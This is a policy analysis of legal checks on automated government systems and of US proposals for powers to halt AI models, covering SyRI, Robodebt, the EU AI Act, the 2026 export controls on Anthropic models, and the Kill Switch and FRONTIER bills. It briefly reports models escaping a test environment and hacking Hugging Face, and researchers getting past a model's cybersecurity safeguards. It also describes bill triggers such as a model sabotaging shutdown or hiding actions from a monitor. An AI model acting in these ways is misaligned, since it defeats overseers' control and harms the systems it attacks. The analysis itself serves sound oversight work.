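The Dutch government decided not to appeal the SyRI ruling. In the Ministry of Social Affairs and Employment's *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Sociale Zaken en Werkgelegenheid* (23 April 2020), State Secretary Tamara van Ark told parliament that no SyRI projects were running, that no new requests had arrived for some time, and that the tool had not proved itself. AlgorithmWatch's *How Dutch activists got an invasive fraud detection algorithm banned* reports that municipalities requested five projects in SyRI's first five years and completed only two. A 2019 newspaper investigation found that SyRI had detected no new fraud. Ministers therefore lost little by accepting the ruling. They would have had more reason to appeal if the system had been saving money every month, and an appeal could have added years to the case.

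Van Ark also wanted to develop a replacement. The court had removed the legal basis for one named instrument, SyRI. Reporters later found that the government had quietly kept using a slightly adapted version in some of the country's poorest neighbourhoods, according to Lighthouse Reports' *The Algorithm Addiction*. After months of this reporting, the government said it would halt all neighbourhood-based projects to detect benefit fraud, according to the same organisation's *Automating Distrust*.

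Parliament can also pass a new law. The claimants invoked the ruling in *Behandeling wetsvoorstel Wet Gegevensverwerking Samenwerkingsverbanden* (2020), the SyRI coalition's letter to the cabinet about a data-sharing bill. The bill took effect as law on 1 March 2025. According to the Government of the Netherlands' *Entry into effect of the Data Processing by Partnerships Act* (2024), it sets strict conditions for four existing partnerships working on matters such as organised crime and money laundering. This is a reasonable response to a court ruling if the new safeguards work, but opponents who think they don't would have to sue again.

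### Robodebt's mistake

Australia's Robodebt scheme was based on a simple error. The Department of Human Services divided a person's yearly income from tax records by the 26 fortnights in a year and compared the result with what the person had reported each fortnight.

Suppose someone earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost the job and correctly reported no earnings while on benefits for the other half. The scheme spread the yearly total of A$26,000 evenly, at A$1,000 a fortnight, and treated the person as having hidden that amount in each of the 13 fortnights on benefits. The department demanded money back unless the person could prove otherwise, sometimes with payslips from years earlier.

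The scheme raised 794,000 false and unlawful debts against about 526,000 people, according to the University of Sydney's *Unraveling robodebt* (2023). Lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for benefits policy, had advised in 2014 that averaging might not comply with the law. Yet the proposal that ministers approved in March 2015 mentioned neither averaging nor the legal problem.

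### Who could have stopped Robodebt

A Royal Commission, a public inquiry that can compel evidence, investigated the scheme from 2022 to 2023. In its preface, reproduced in the Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), it called the ineffectiveness of the institutional checks "disheartening". The National Anti-Corruption Commission then examined six people the inquiry referred to it.

| Who | What they could have done | What happened |
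|---|---|---|
| Ministers on the budget committee | Refuse the scheme or ask Parliament to change the law | Approved it in March 2015 on incomplete information |
| Department of Social Services | Insist on its own legal advice | Helped defend the scheme in 2017 |
| Commonwealth Ombudsman | Publish its doubts or seek a tribunal's opinion | Reported in April 2017 that the scheme complied with the law |
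| Administrative Appeals Tribunal | Cancel the debts of people who appealed | Ruled against the method repeatedly, but the scheme continued |
| Solicitor-General | Give authoritative legal advice when asked | Advised in September 2019 that averaging was not enough to prove a debt |
| Federal Court | Declare a debt unlawful | Did so in November 2019, after the government conceded |

The best chance to stop the scheme came in January 2017, when the Department of Human Services paused it after heavy public criticism. The Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, was examining the scheme at the time. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) found that Serena Wilson, a senior official at Social Services, intentionally misled the Ombudsman's investigation. It also found that another official, Mark Withnell, had misled Social Services while the 2015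 proposal was being prepared. The Commission cleared the other four people it investigated of corruption. It referred nobody for prosecution, partly because key admissions could not be used as evidence in a criminal trial.

The Ombudsman's office still had reasons to press harder. Richard Glenn, then acting Ombudsman, told the inquiry he had doubts about the department's legal advice and should have referred the matter to a tribunal, according to InDaily's *Dept kept documents about robodebt legality from Ombudsman inquiry* (2023). The Royal Commission concluded that he should at least have formally recommended outside legal advice, as quoted in The Canberra Times' *Doubts over robodebt lawfulness should have been obvious*. Instead, his office's favourable report helped restart the paused scheme. A weak review like this can be worse than none because officials can cite it against later critics.

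The tribunal got the law right but could decide only the appeals before it. The University of Sydney counts 220 findings of illegality that the government neither followed nor appealed. An appeal might have produced a prominent ruling against the whole robodebt scheme. Instead, the department gave up the debt in each case it lost and kept collecting the others. Elizabeth Bundy, who ran the department's internal reviews, admitted that she had never read a significant 2017 ruling against the debts, according to The New Daily's *Official never read key robodebt ruling* (2023).

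In early 2019 Madeleine Masterton challenged her debt in the Federal Court with the help of Victoria Legal Aid. Government lawyers advised in March that her case "does not appear to be hopeless", as The Mandarin's *Frank and fearless advice in the robodebt royal commission final report* recounts. The department then recalculated her debt as zero, which left her with little to sue over. Legal Aid brought a second case for Deanna Amato. In November the government stopped raising debts solely from averaged income and conceded every point in her case just before trial, according to Carney (2019), in *Robodebt failed its day in court, what now?*

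According to the Australian Government's *Government Response*, the Royal Commission found that Robodebt's probable illegality had become apparent by the beginning of 2017. The scheme ran for almost three more years, and the court cases that ended it took up only about the last nine months. Most of the delay came from officials who kept the scheme going and from the difficulty of getting a suitable case before a judge.

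The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) made 57 recommendations, including a legal duty for officials to help the Ombudsman, publication of important tribunal decisions, and a body to audit automated decisions. These would have made Robodebt's illegality much harder to hide. But none would give an outside body the power to suspend a scheme, so a determined department could still keep one running until a court ruled against it.

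### Which lessons apply to more capable models

The Dutch government described SyRI as adding up points, and Australia's Robodebt divided annual income by 26 to estimate fortnightly income. Neither case tested whether a court can handle a system that reads documents, reasons about them and writes a different explanation for each person.

The lessons about officials still apply, because departments can hide legal advice, settle awkward cases and treat a lost appeal as an isolated mistake whatever software they use. A challenge to legal authority also works the same way. If no statute lets the disability agency withhold payments on suspicion, the fraud model's accuracy is irrelevant.

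Error will probably be harder to prove with a capable model than it was with Robodebt. Anyone could check Robodebt's arithmetic by hand, and the same flaw affected every debt that relied on averaging. A capable model might treat most claimants correctly and fail those who describe their illness in unusual words. Lawyers could infer little about the next case from one claimant's victory, and they would need access to thousands of decisions to find the pattern. But an agency that keeps good records could rerun old cases through the model and measure its errors, which is difficult to do with two hundred human examiners.

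### Standing, secrecy, deference and delay

A court can act only if someone has standing, meaning a sufficient personal stake to bring the case. The two writers who sued in the SyRI case lacked standing because they could not show that the system had processed their data, and the government had no duty to tell them whether it had. The case went ahead because Dutch law also lets organisations sue in the general interest.

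American law is stricter about who can sue. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International USA* (2013), the Supreme Court dismissed a challenge to surveillance under Section 702 because the lawyers, journalists and rights groups who sued could not show that the government had intercepted their communications or was certain to do so. A claimant whose payments stop because of the fraud model would easily have standing, but someone whom a secret model only ranks or monitors might never find out and so never be able to sue.

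Secrecy about how a system works can also help a claimant. In 2017 a federal judge let Houston teachers pursue a due process claim over their performance scores because the formula belonged to a private company and the teachers could not check its results. The school district later settled. But in national security cases, the US government can invoke the state secrets privilege to withhold evidence, and a judge may have to dismiss a case that cannot proceed without that evidence.

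Judges also defer more to the executive on military matters, as the D.C. Circuit did when it refused to suspend the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic. This deference is reasonable because judges know little about battlefields and a mistaken order could get people killed. The same reasoning does not justify deferring to a benefits agency, whose errors a court can examine without endangering anyone.

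The SyRI case took 22 months from summons to judgment. A supplier could replace a model several times in that time, and the government could then argue that the lawsuit concerns a version it no longer uses. Temporary orders can reduce the delay. Anthropic won one within about a month of the President's ban, but it could afford excellent lawyers, which people living on disability benefits usually can't. Since *Trump v. CASA* (2025), federal judges have had less power to protect people who are not part of a case. A claimant who wants to stop the fraud model for everyone may therefore need to bring a class action or ask the court to set aside the agency's policy.

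### Permission before police scan a crowd

The European Union's AI Act avoids some of these problems by requiring police to get permission first. It generally forbids them to use real-time remote biometric identification, which identifies people in public places from live footage of their faces or other bodily features. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* lists three narrow exceptions: searching for certain victims and missing people, responding to imminent threats to life or of terrorism, and finding suspects in listed serious crimes. A country that wants its police to use an exception must also pass a national law allowing it.

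Even then, *Article 5* of the Act requires a judge or an independent administrative authority to approve each use in advance, and the decision is binding. Because the surveillance is prohibited by default, a judge can refuse it without anyone first having to discover it and prove standing.

In a justified emergency, police can begin a search without approval but must request it within 24 hours. Recital 35 of the EU AI Act limits this to cases where getting approval first is "effectively and objectively impossible". If the authority refuses, police must stop immediately and delete the data and results. But Article 5 sets no deadline for the authority's answer, so a search could continue for days if national law doesn't set one either. Deleting the data also cannot undo everything officers did with a match in the meantime.

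Verfassungsblog's *AI Act and the Prohibition of Real-Time Biometric Identification* (2024) explains that the Act treats searches of recorded footage differently. Police searching recordings for a suspect will have up to 48 hours to request approval, and they will not need approval for the initial identification of a suspect from facts directly linked to the crime. This rule does not yet apply because it is part of the Act's duties for high-risk systems. EDRi's *How to fight Biometric Mass Surveillance after the AI Act*, a guide by a network of digital rights groups, argues that police are not allowed to use such searches until their country has updated its laws to meet the Act's conditions.

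### Regulators that can order a system out of service

For most other AI, the Act relies on market surveillance authorities, the national regulators that check whether products follow EU rules. Anyone with grounds to suspect a violation can complain to one without showing personal harm. The regulator can demand documents and training data for a high-risk system, and source code if other checks are not enough. For police and migration systems, the regulator must be a data protection authority or a similarly independent body.

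If the regulator finds that a system presents a risk and breaks the Act, it can order the organisation responsible to fix, withdraw or recall the system within 15 working days at most. Withdrawal stops a system from reaching new users, while a recall can take it out of service where officials already use it. If the organisation does not act, the regulator can itself ban or recall the system.

On paper this is much faster than the SyRI lawsuit and stronger than anything the Australian Ombudsman could do, but a regulator can also lack staff or accept a misleading answer from a ministry. Each country decides whether and how heavily to fine its own public bodies, so some may face little penalty for ignoring the rules. The Act would probably not have covered Robodebt, because its definition of AI excludes software that only follows rules written by people.

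### What applies in December 2026

The Act's detailed duties for high-risk AI, including human oversight and risk management, were due to apply to many government uses from 2 August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them when it came into force on 27 July.

| Rule | Start date |
|---|---|
| Original prohibitions, including social scoring and most real-time identification by police | 2 February 2025 |
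| Most transparency duties, such as telling people that they are dealing with AI | 2 August 2026 |
| New bans on AI that makes intimate images without consent or child sexual abuse material | 2 December 2026 |
| High-risk duties for listed uses, including benefits, policing and migration | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk duties for AI in regulated products | 2028 |

AKOS's *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a Slovenian regulator's summary, gives the new dates. Steptoe's *EU AI Act amendments enter into force*, a law firm's analysis, confirms that the existing prohibitions remain in force, so a regulator can act now against a public body that uses AI for social scoring. But if a European agency ran the fraud model, the regulator could not yet order the agency to stop merely because the model lacked the human oversight that the Act will require. Public authorities may have even longer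 to fix older systems, since the Act as passed in 2024 gave them until August 2030 to make many high-risk systems already in use comply.

The delay gives agencies time to prepare, and the technical standards for meeting the duties were late. It also gives agencies another year to come to depend on systems that no regulator has checked against those duties, which may make it harder to order a stop later.

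### Military and national security systems

The AI Act does not apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether a public body or a private company runs them. The exclusion depends on the purpose, so if an intelligence agency lends its exempt face-matching software to the police for an ordinary criminal investigation, the Act applies to that use.

The EU AI Act excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so no market surveillance authority can order an army to stop using an AI system that recommends targets. European governments insisted on keeping national security under their own control, and a product regulator would be badly placed to judge a weapon. The European Convention on Human Rights has no equivalent blanket exclusion. Someone could therefore still challenge an intelligence system under Article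 8, as the SyRI coalition did with a Dutch welfare fraud system, but would first have to learn that the intelligence system existed.

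## Government power to stop AI systems run by companies

When a company runs the AI model that an agency uses, officials can stop the agency's use through an order to the company. In June 2026 the Commerce Department restricted two new Anthropic models because it feared foreign misuse. The restriction also affected the National Security Agency (NSA), which was using the latest version of one of the models, according to Nextgov's *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models* (2026).

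What such an order would stop depends on where the model runs. If the hypothetical fraud model runs on its supplier's servers, an order to the supplier would also stop the disability agency's scores. If an agency has its own copy, as the Pentagon does with Claude Gov, the supplier may not be able to switch it off.

### Older emergency laws

Congress has not given any official a general power to shut down a commercial AI model, so a President who wants to shut one down has to use a law written for another purpose.

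The Defense Production Act of 1950, most of which Congress has to renew periodically, is better suited to keeping a model running than to stopping it. It lets the President require companies to accept orders needed for national defence and fill them before other work, which is why Hegseth could threaten Anthropic with it. The President can also allocate materials, services and facilities for defence, and might try to deprive a company of computing capacity by directing its chips to military work. But the President can't control the general distribution of a material in the civilian market without first finding that it is scarce and essential to defence. Improvising would also be legally risky, since Truman lost the steel seizure case partly because he bypassed procedures that Congress had written into laws including this one.

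The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 lets the President, after declaring a national emergency over a foreign threat, block transactions in which a foreign country or foreign national has an interest. The President could use this power to stop Americans from dealing with a Chinese AI supplier or to cut an American company off from its customers abroad, but it is poorly suited to stopping an American company from serving Americans.

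Congress also excluded personal communications and "informational materials", such as films and publications, from that Act. When President Trump used it against the Chinese-owned video app TikTok in 2020, two federal courts blocked the restrictions, largely because of those exclusions. A company whose chatbot writes text for its users would probably argue that the exclusions apply to it too. In *Learning Resources v. Trump* (2026), the Supreme Court held that the Act does not let a President impose tariffs, which also suggests that judges will not read its general wording very broadly. But in January 2025 the Court upheld a 2024 statute that Congress wrote specifically for TikTok.

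Section 706 of the Communications Act of 1934 lets the President close facilities for wire communication, or put them under government control, after proclaiming a war or a threat of war. The government could argue that a data centre running an AI system for users over a cable is such a facility. The company would reply that Congress was thinking of telephones and telegraphs, and that closing a service millions of people use to read and write restricts their speech. No President appears to have used section 706 against an internet service, so there is no ruling to show who would win.

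Export controls have had the most effect on AI companies. Under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the Commerce Department can require a licence before a company sends certain goods, software or technology abroad, or shares technology with a foreign national inside the United States. It can impose this requirement by writing to a single company, without making a public rule. Congress exempted these decisions from the Administrative Procedure Act, the law Anthropic used successfully against the Pentagon. A company challenging one therefore has to argue that Commerce exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a challenge to export controls on encryption, a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code. Courts have not settled whether it also protects access to an AI model.

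### How Commerce took Fable and Mythos offline

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public in early June 2026. Mythos 5 is the same underlying model with some cybersecurity safeguards removed, and Anthropic offered it only to vetted organisations, mainly for cyberdefence. Researchers at Amazon then found a way around Fable's safeguards to make it identify software weaknesses and demonstrate how to exploit them, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026).

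On Friday 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before any foreign person anywhere could access either model. The rule covered Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States. It did not restrict Americans, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. Older models such as Claude Opus 4.8 stayed available.

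Anthropic described the problem as narrow and said it had received no detailed written support for the government's position, according to Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*. Gulf News' *AI firm pulls Fable, Mythos models after Trump export control directive* reported that the company also publicly disagreed with how the government had handled the matter.

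On 26 June, Lutnick relaxed the controls with a second letter that let certain "trusted partners", about 100 organisations according to Nextgov, use Mythos 5. Fable stayed offline until 30 June, when he lifted the restrictions on both models (Asokan, 2026, *US Lifts Export Limitations On Anthropic AI Models*), ending the episode after 18 days. In a post quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, Lutnick cited a new evaluation of the risk that the models would fall into the wrong hands.

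The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds in the June letter. One is a provision of the 2018 Act that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a regulation that lets Commerce require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia.

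Both grounds were new when applied to an AI model. Commerce had never treated a model itself as controlled technology, as distinct from its source code or weights (the numbers that training produces). It also treated remote use of a model as an export, although it had taken the opposite view of cloud software in three advisory opinions on its website, from 2009, 2011 and 2014. And it relied on a rule about particular countries to restrict every foreign person, including Canadians.

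Mayer Brown adds that Congress is considering a bill to give Commerce power over remote access, which suggests that Commerce lacks it now. This evidence is fairly weak, since legislators also write bills to settle doubts about existing law. The advisory opinions are a bigger problem for the government because companies had relied on them for years. Commerce had a better case on the facts. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported offensive abilities gave Commerce some basis to worry about foreign military intelligence.

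Legion LegalTech, a Fable customer with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the June letter, arguing in part that Commerce had exceeded its powers. Because Lutnick withdrew the controls so soon, a court may never decide the question, and Commerce could try the same method again. A second letter might do less damage if Anthropic can by then separate foreign users from American ones. If it can't, an export rule that allows Americans to use a model will again pause it for them too.

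### Voluntary sharing before release

Ten days before the Commerce letter, President Trump had taken a much gentler approach. His order of 2 June, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), set up a voluntary arrangement for companies to show the government their most advanced models before release.

The executive order gave the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) 60 days to create classified tests of models' hacking abilities. They must also decide how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model", according to McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security*. The voluntary framework was due by 1 August, according to Latham & Watkins' *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model*. Skadden's *New AI Executive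 Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* (2026) advises developers to plan for up to 30 days of government access before a release.

Officials who dislike what they find in those 30 days can't use the order to block the release. Alston & Bird's *New Executive Order Promotes AI Innovation While Strengthening Cybersecurity Defenses* points out that the order expressly disclaims any power to create licensing or preclearance requirements. Trump was due to sign a broader version on 21 May but rejected it hours beforehand, reportedly after his former AI adviser David Sacks raised concerns, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR.

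The Commerce letter gave companies more reason to agree to voluntary government requests. On 26 June, OpenAI previewed its next models to the government and, at the government's request, released them first to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) identifies the model concerned as GPT-5.6. No law appears to have required the limited release, but OpenAI had just seen a competitor lose two products in an afternoon. OpenAI called the limited release a short-term step toward wider release.

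Early sharing could still benefit both sides, because a weakness that officials find before release disrupts nobody's work. But Commerce could use the shared test results as evidence for another letter, which gives a cautious company a reason to share less.

### Four proposals for a clearer power

Four proposals would replace this improvisation with a rule about who may stop a model and why. None was law by early December 2026.

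| Proposal | Who decides | Trigger | Review | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) | Secretary of Homeland Security | An incident has occurred, such as a model resisting shutdown, or unintended conduct that causes at least 10 deaths or $100 million in damage | Reconsideration by the Secretary, or the D.C. Circuit | In the House Homeland Security Committee in late November |
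| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | Secretary of Commerce | "Imminent catastrophic risk" | A hearing inside the department, then a federal court once the order is final | In the House Energy and Commerce Committee; one of its two sponsors is rewriting it |
| Anthropic's draft | A court, at the government's request | Imminent catastrophic risk | The court must agree before the government can block a model | Company draft; Anthropic said in October that it would revise part of it |
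| Sanders and Casar bill | Congress | The law itself imposes a pause | Constitutional challenge in court | Not enacted |

### The AI Kill Switch Act

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill in the US House of Representatives, would require large AI companies to maintain the technical ability to stop a model from answering, cut off its users or shut it down. Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced it on 23 July, days after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models.

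The duty would apply to systems whose computing power would cost more than $100 million at market prices. It would cover only companies that offer such a system to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. Homeland Security could change both definitions by rule every year.

The Secretary, acting through CISA, could issue an emergency order after finding that a "covered incident" had occurred. A model that sabotaged a lawful shutdown instruction, hid its actions from a monitor or pursued a goal that nobody intended in a high-stakes setting would qualify, even if it hurt no one. The response would have to be proportionate, so the Secretary could order the company to slow a model or disable one capability before ordering a full shutdown. The company would carry out the order itself. Homeland Security would have no means of shutting down a model directly, as the news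 agency Anadolu explains.

A company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, but the order would stay in force. If the Secretary did not answer within five days, the request would fail. The company could also seek review in the D.C. Circuit within 60 days. Defying an order could cost $20 million a day. The bill sets no expiration date for orders and no test for lifting them, so a pause could become a halt even if no one decided to make it permanent.

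The bill has no exemption for models that government agencies use, so its requirement that companies keep a working switch may conflict with NSPM-11's rule against companies disabling national security systems in the field. A switch that works only after a government order might satisfy both. It is less clear what a company would have to do about a copy of its model on Pentagon computers that the company cannot access.

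### The FRONTIER Act

On the same day, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced a much longer bill in the US House of Representatives, the *FRONTIER Act* (2026). It would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a frontier model. The bill defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 computing operations.

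The Secretary would have to find an "imminent catastrophic risk". A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve certain conduct by the model, such as helping someone build a biological weapon, launching a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight or escaping its developer's control.

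The bill defines an "imminent" catastrophic risk as one that is "present or impending". On a literal reading, this covers a risk that exists now even if the disaster itself is not near. A Secretary could argue that any model able to help build a biological weapon presents such a risk from the day of its release.

Orders would come in two stages. A provisional order could take effect at once on a preliminary judgement, without a technical assessment, and would last up to 45 days. The company could apply for a hearing within 10 days, and the department would have to hold the hearing and decide within another 30 days. The Secretary would have to show that adequate evidence supports the order. A final order would require written findings and last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it only by making a new finding on current facts.

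No court could suspend a provisional order, although a company could still argue that the Act itself is unconstitutional. The 18-day restriction on Fable and Mythos would have ended before any judge could examine the evidence for it. A federal court in Washington could review final orders and set aside any that were arbitrary or unlawful. A person who wilfully violated an order could face up to 10 years in prison.

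The bill would also make this procedure the only way for any federal official, including the President, to restrict a frontier model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. A company could sue over an order that did not follow the procedure. These rules would have made the June letter harder to defend, but an official could still cite a different reason, such as espionage, and rely on export law.

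The FRONTIER Act's definition of catastrophic risk excludes the "lawful activity of the Federal Government", so the Commerce Department could not base an order on a danger that came from the Pentagon's lawful use of a model. An order based on some other danger could still cut off agencies that use the model through the company. The Act therefore constrains AI companies, and it restrains dangerous government uses only as a side effect of orders against those companies.

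Under the bill, a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would write the rules. The bill introduces this post in its list of definitions, and *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* criticises the bill for doing so little to establish the office. An office with too few engineers could struggle to judge a technical emergency within 45 days.

### Anthropic's draft and the Sanders and Casar bill

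Anthropic circulated its own bill in Congress, and Politico published the confidential text on 16 October. Under the draft, the government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026). Safety advocates called the draft weaker than the main bill before Congress. Anthropic said the wording that would override some state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

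Anthropic would benefit from a rule that makes its models harder to stop, which is a good reason to read the draft sceptically. It also had more reason than any other company to want a judge involved, because it had lost access to its federal customers in February and had taken two models offline in June.

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would have Congress impose a pause by statute and create a new department. The pause would not require an official to find an emergency first, so no official could prevent it by declining to do so. However, it would apply whether or not a particular model was dangerous, and its effect would depend heavily on who could end it. If the new department could lift the pause, it would hold much the same power as the Secretaries in the other bills. If only Congress could, the President or a minority of senators could keep the pause in place long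 after most members wanted to end it.

### Prospects in Congress

Lieu wants the Kill Switch Act passed before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). If it fails, he will be well placed to reintroduce it because House Democrats elected him to their fourth-ranking post in November.

The FRONTIER Act is less settled. In September, Obernolte said he hoped for a hearing in November and perhaps a vote in December (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). By late November, Trahan was rewriting the bill without his agreement. The original would stop states from adding their own duties on transparency, audits and incident reports, while her version would override only weaker state laws. By 26 November, she had published a summary but no bill text.

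Democrats will hold at least 259 House seats and 56 Senate seats, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). They would still need four more votes to end debate in the Senate, and about 31 more representatives and 11 more senators to override a veto by President Trump. A law that restricts the President's own options, as the FRONTIER Act would, therefore needs substantial Republican support or the President's consent.

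### Whether officials could act in time

Supporters of a halt power argue that the government can't wait for a lawsuit when an AI agent can attack a computer network in minutes. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, a safety group, said in a statement quoted by Roll Call that no law guarantees that the companies building the most powerful models can shut them down.

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, doubts that officials would act quickly enough either. Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026) quotes him as saying it is "very unlikely" that the government could use such a law immediately against a cyber intrusion. The bill's deadlines support his view, since a company would have 15 days to report an incident and a fast attack would be over by then. The FRONTIER Act is somewhat quicker, requiring a licensed outside evaluator who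 finds an imminent catastrophic risk to tell the Secretary within 72 hours.

The company will usually notice a danger first, so requiring it to build and maintain a working shutdown switch could prevent more harm than the Secretary's power to order the company to use it. That power matters most when a company knows about the danger but would rather keep selling. A few days' delay is tolerable in that situation, and a judge could probably hear both sides first, since courts already grant temporary orders within days or even hours.

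The Kill Switch Act might not have applied to the Hugging Face breach that prompted it. The breach began during an internal test and involved a model that OpenAI had not released, but the bill excludes incidents that occur in structured testing and covers models that companies offer to others. The FRONTIER Act does cover internal use, but Commerce would have needed to find a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. A break-in at one company might not have met that threshold.

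### Mistakes and political misuse

Officials may also stop a safe model, because they would often be acting on incomplete evidence, as Commerce may have been in June. Commerce withdrew its first letter 18 days later, but this does not show whether the letter was a mistake, because Anthropic was working with the government in the meantime and may have reduced the danger. Requiring more people to agree before stopping a model would prevent some mistaken stops, but it would also leave some dangerous models running.

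The Kill Switch Act limits mistakes by requiring an incident before the government can act, but some qualifying incidents are hard to establish. For example, concealing an "intention" from a monitor counts as an incident, and engineers can disagree about whether a model has intentions. The government also could do nothing about a model that had so far behaved well, even if tests showed it could help someone release a pathogen. The FRONTIER Act would allow action before any harm but relies more on the Secretary's prediction.

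Thierer warns that companies may treat the legal minimum as a "false baseline of safety" and stop competing to exceed it. The rules on shutdown equipment could have this effect. The objection is much weaker against the emergency order itself, since companies are unlikely to become careless because the government might shut down their products.

The events of 2026 make the risk of political misuse harder to dismiss. Judge Lin found that the administration had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its speech, and the Commerce letter reached the same company less than four months after the President's ban. The Amazon research gave Commerce a plausible separate reason for the letter. But a Secretary whom the President can fire at will could use a real safety problem as an excuse to punish a critic, or overlook the same problem at a friendlier company. Both House bills say that the Secretary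 "may" issue an order, so neither lets anyone force the Secretary to issue one.

Requiring a court to approve orders beforehand, as Anthropic's draft does, would protect critics best. The FRONTIER Act's written findings and expiry dates would also help, but the act bans court review of provisional orders, so a company could go up to 45 days without review and permanently lose customers in that time. Congress could keep immediate orders but let a judge suspend any issued without serious evidence. The Kill Switch Act comes closer to this because it lets a company go to court as soon as it receives an order.

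### Services that depend on the model

Halting a model can itself be dangerous if hospitals, power companies or benefit offices have built it into their work. Greenberg Traurig warned after the June letter that companies may not know which of their tools rely on a restricted model, because software can route requests to it automatically. TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI* (2026) raised the same concern about continuity under Lieu's bill.

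The Kill Switch Act would partly address this. Homeland Security would have to consider the risk to critical infrastructure when writing its rules, and could require companies to be able to move customers to a backup system or an earlier version. The FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary restrict a model for particular users or purposes, such as closing a chatbot to the public while a hospital kept using it. In June, by contrast, the NSA could not rely on an exemption until Commerce wrote one.

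These provisions help only if the customer can keep working without the restricted model. The disability agency could go back to reading files by hand only if it had kept some of its examiners. A backup from the same company could fail too. Under the FRONTIER Act, an order normally covers every version that anyone makes by adjusting the restricted model's weights, so a version tuned for benefit claims could go offline along with the original.

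## The proposal that Congress approve individual AI deployments

In May 2026, O'Keefe proposed that officials be barred from using an advanced AI system in the functions most open to abuse unless Congress had approved that particular system by law. This would restrain the government itself, whereas the emergency bills before Congress would mainly restrain AI companies.

### How approval would work

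Congress would first name the Protected Use Cases, which are government functions where AI could endanger the constitutional order and where remedies after the fact do little good. O'Keefe suggests criminal investigations, prosecutions, domestic intelligence work and military deployments inside the United States. Many agencies would have none of these functions. The disability agency could probably let its fraud model rank files without a congressional vote, but might need one before using the model to build criminal cases against claimants.

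A statute would then forbid AI in those functions unless Congress specifically permitted it. O'Keefe would include two permissions from the start. One would cover kinds of AI that seem unlikely to severely threaten liberty, such as "narrow" systems, which do a limited task. The other would cover testing and development, because an agency can't describe a system to Congress in detail until it has built and tested a version.

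Congress would also pay generously for prototypes, since suppliers might otherwise be reluctant to build something that legislators could reject. The agency would brief the relevant committees as it worked and ask them which tests to run. The President would then send Congress a detailed proposal covering the AI models in the system, the safeguards, the test results, and who could use the system and for what. After negotiating changes, Congress would vote on an ordinary bill. If it became law, the agency could use that system, but the ban would still apply to all others.

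The bill could set an expiry date for the approval, require regular reports, and cancel the approval if the agency broke any safeguard. It could also list permitted modifications. O'Keefe would let agencies improve security and the user interface without returning to Congress, but not adapt the software to a riskier use. Congress could start with a small deployment and expand it as members gained confidence.

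Federal employees who wilfully broke the ban, and suppliers who wilfully helped them, would face civil and criminal penalties. O'Keefe models these penalties on the Antideficiency Act, under which prosecutors appear never to have charged anyone. The prosecutors who enforced the AI ban would work for the President whose officials had broken it, and the President could pardon the offenders. O'Keefe does not address either problem. The penalties for suppliers may therefore matter more, because a company that expects to outlast the administration has reason to fear prosecution under the next one.

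### A search for crimes in merged data

O'Keefe illustrates the danger by describing a system that uses only lawfully collected information. It combines records that agencies already hold, such as mortgage applications and intelligence, with purchased data, public camera footage and material from the internet. It then identifies possible crimes, obtains warrants for more information and decides whether to recommend prosecution. It would probably find thousands of crimes that nobody had noticed.

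Suppose an AI system finds 10,000 people who seem to have lied on mortgage applications. Half have donated to the President's party and half to the opposition. The Justice Department can prosecute only 200 of them, and it picks 180 from the opposition's donors. All 180 may be guilty, and every warrant may be valid. Choosing defendants for their politics is unconstitutional. But to prove it, a defendant usually has to show that the government spared similar people and intended to discriminate, and the evidence for that is inside the government's own system.

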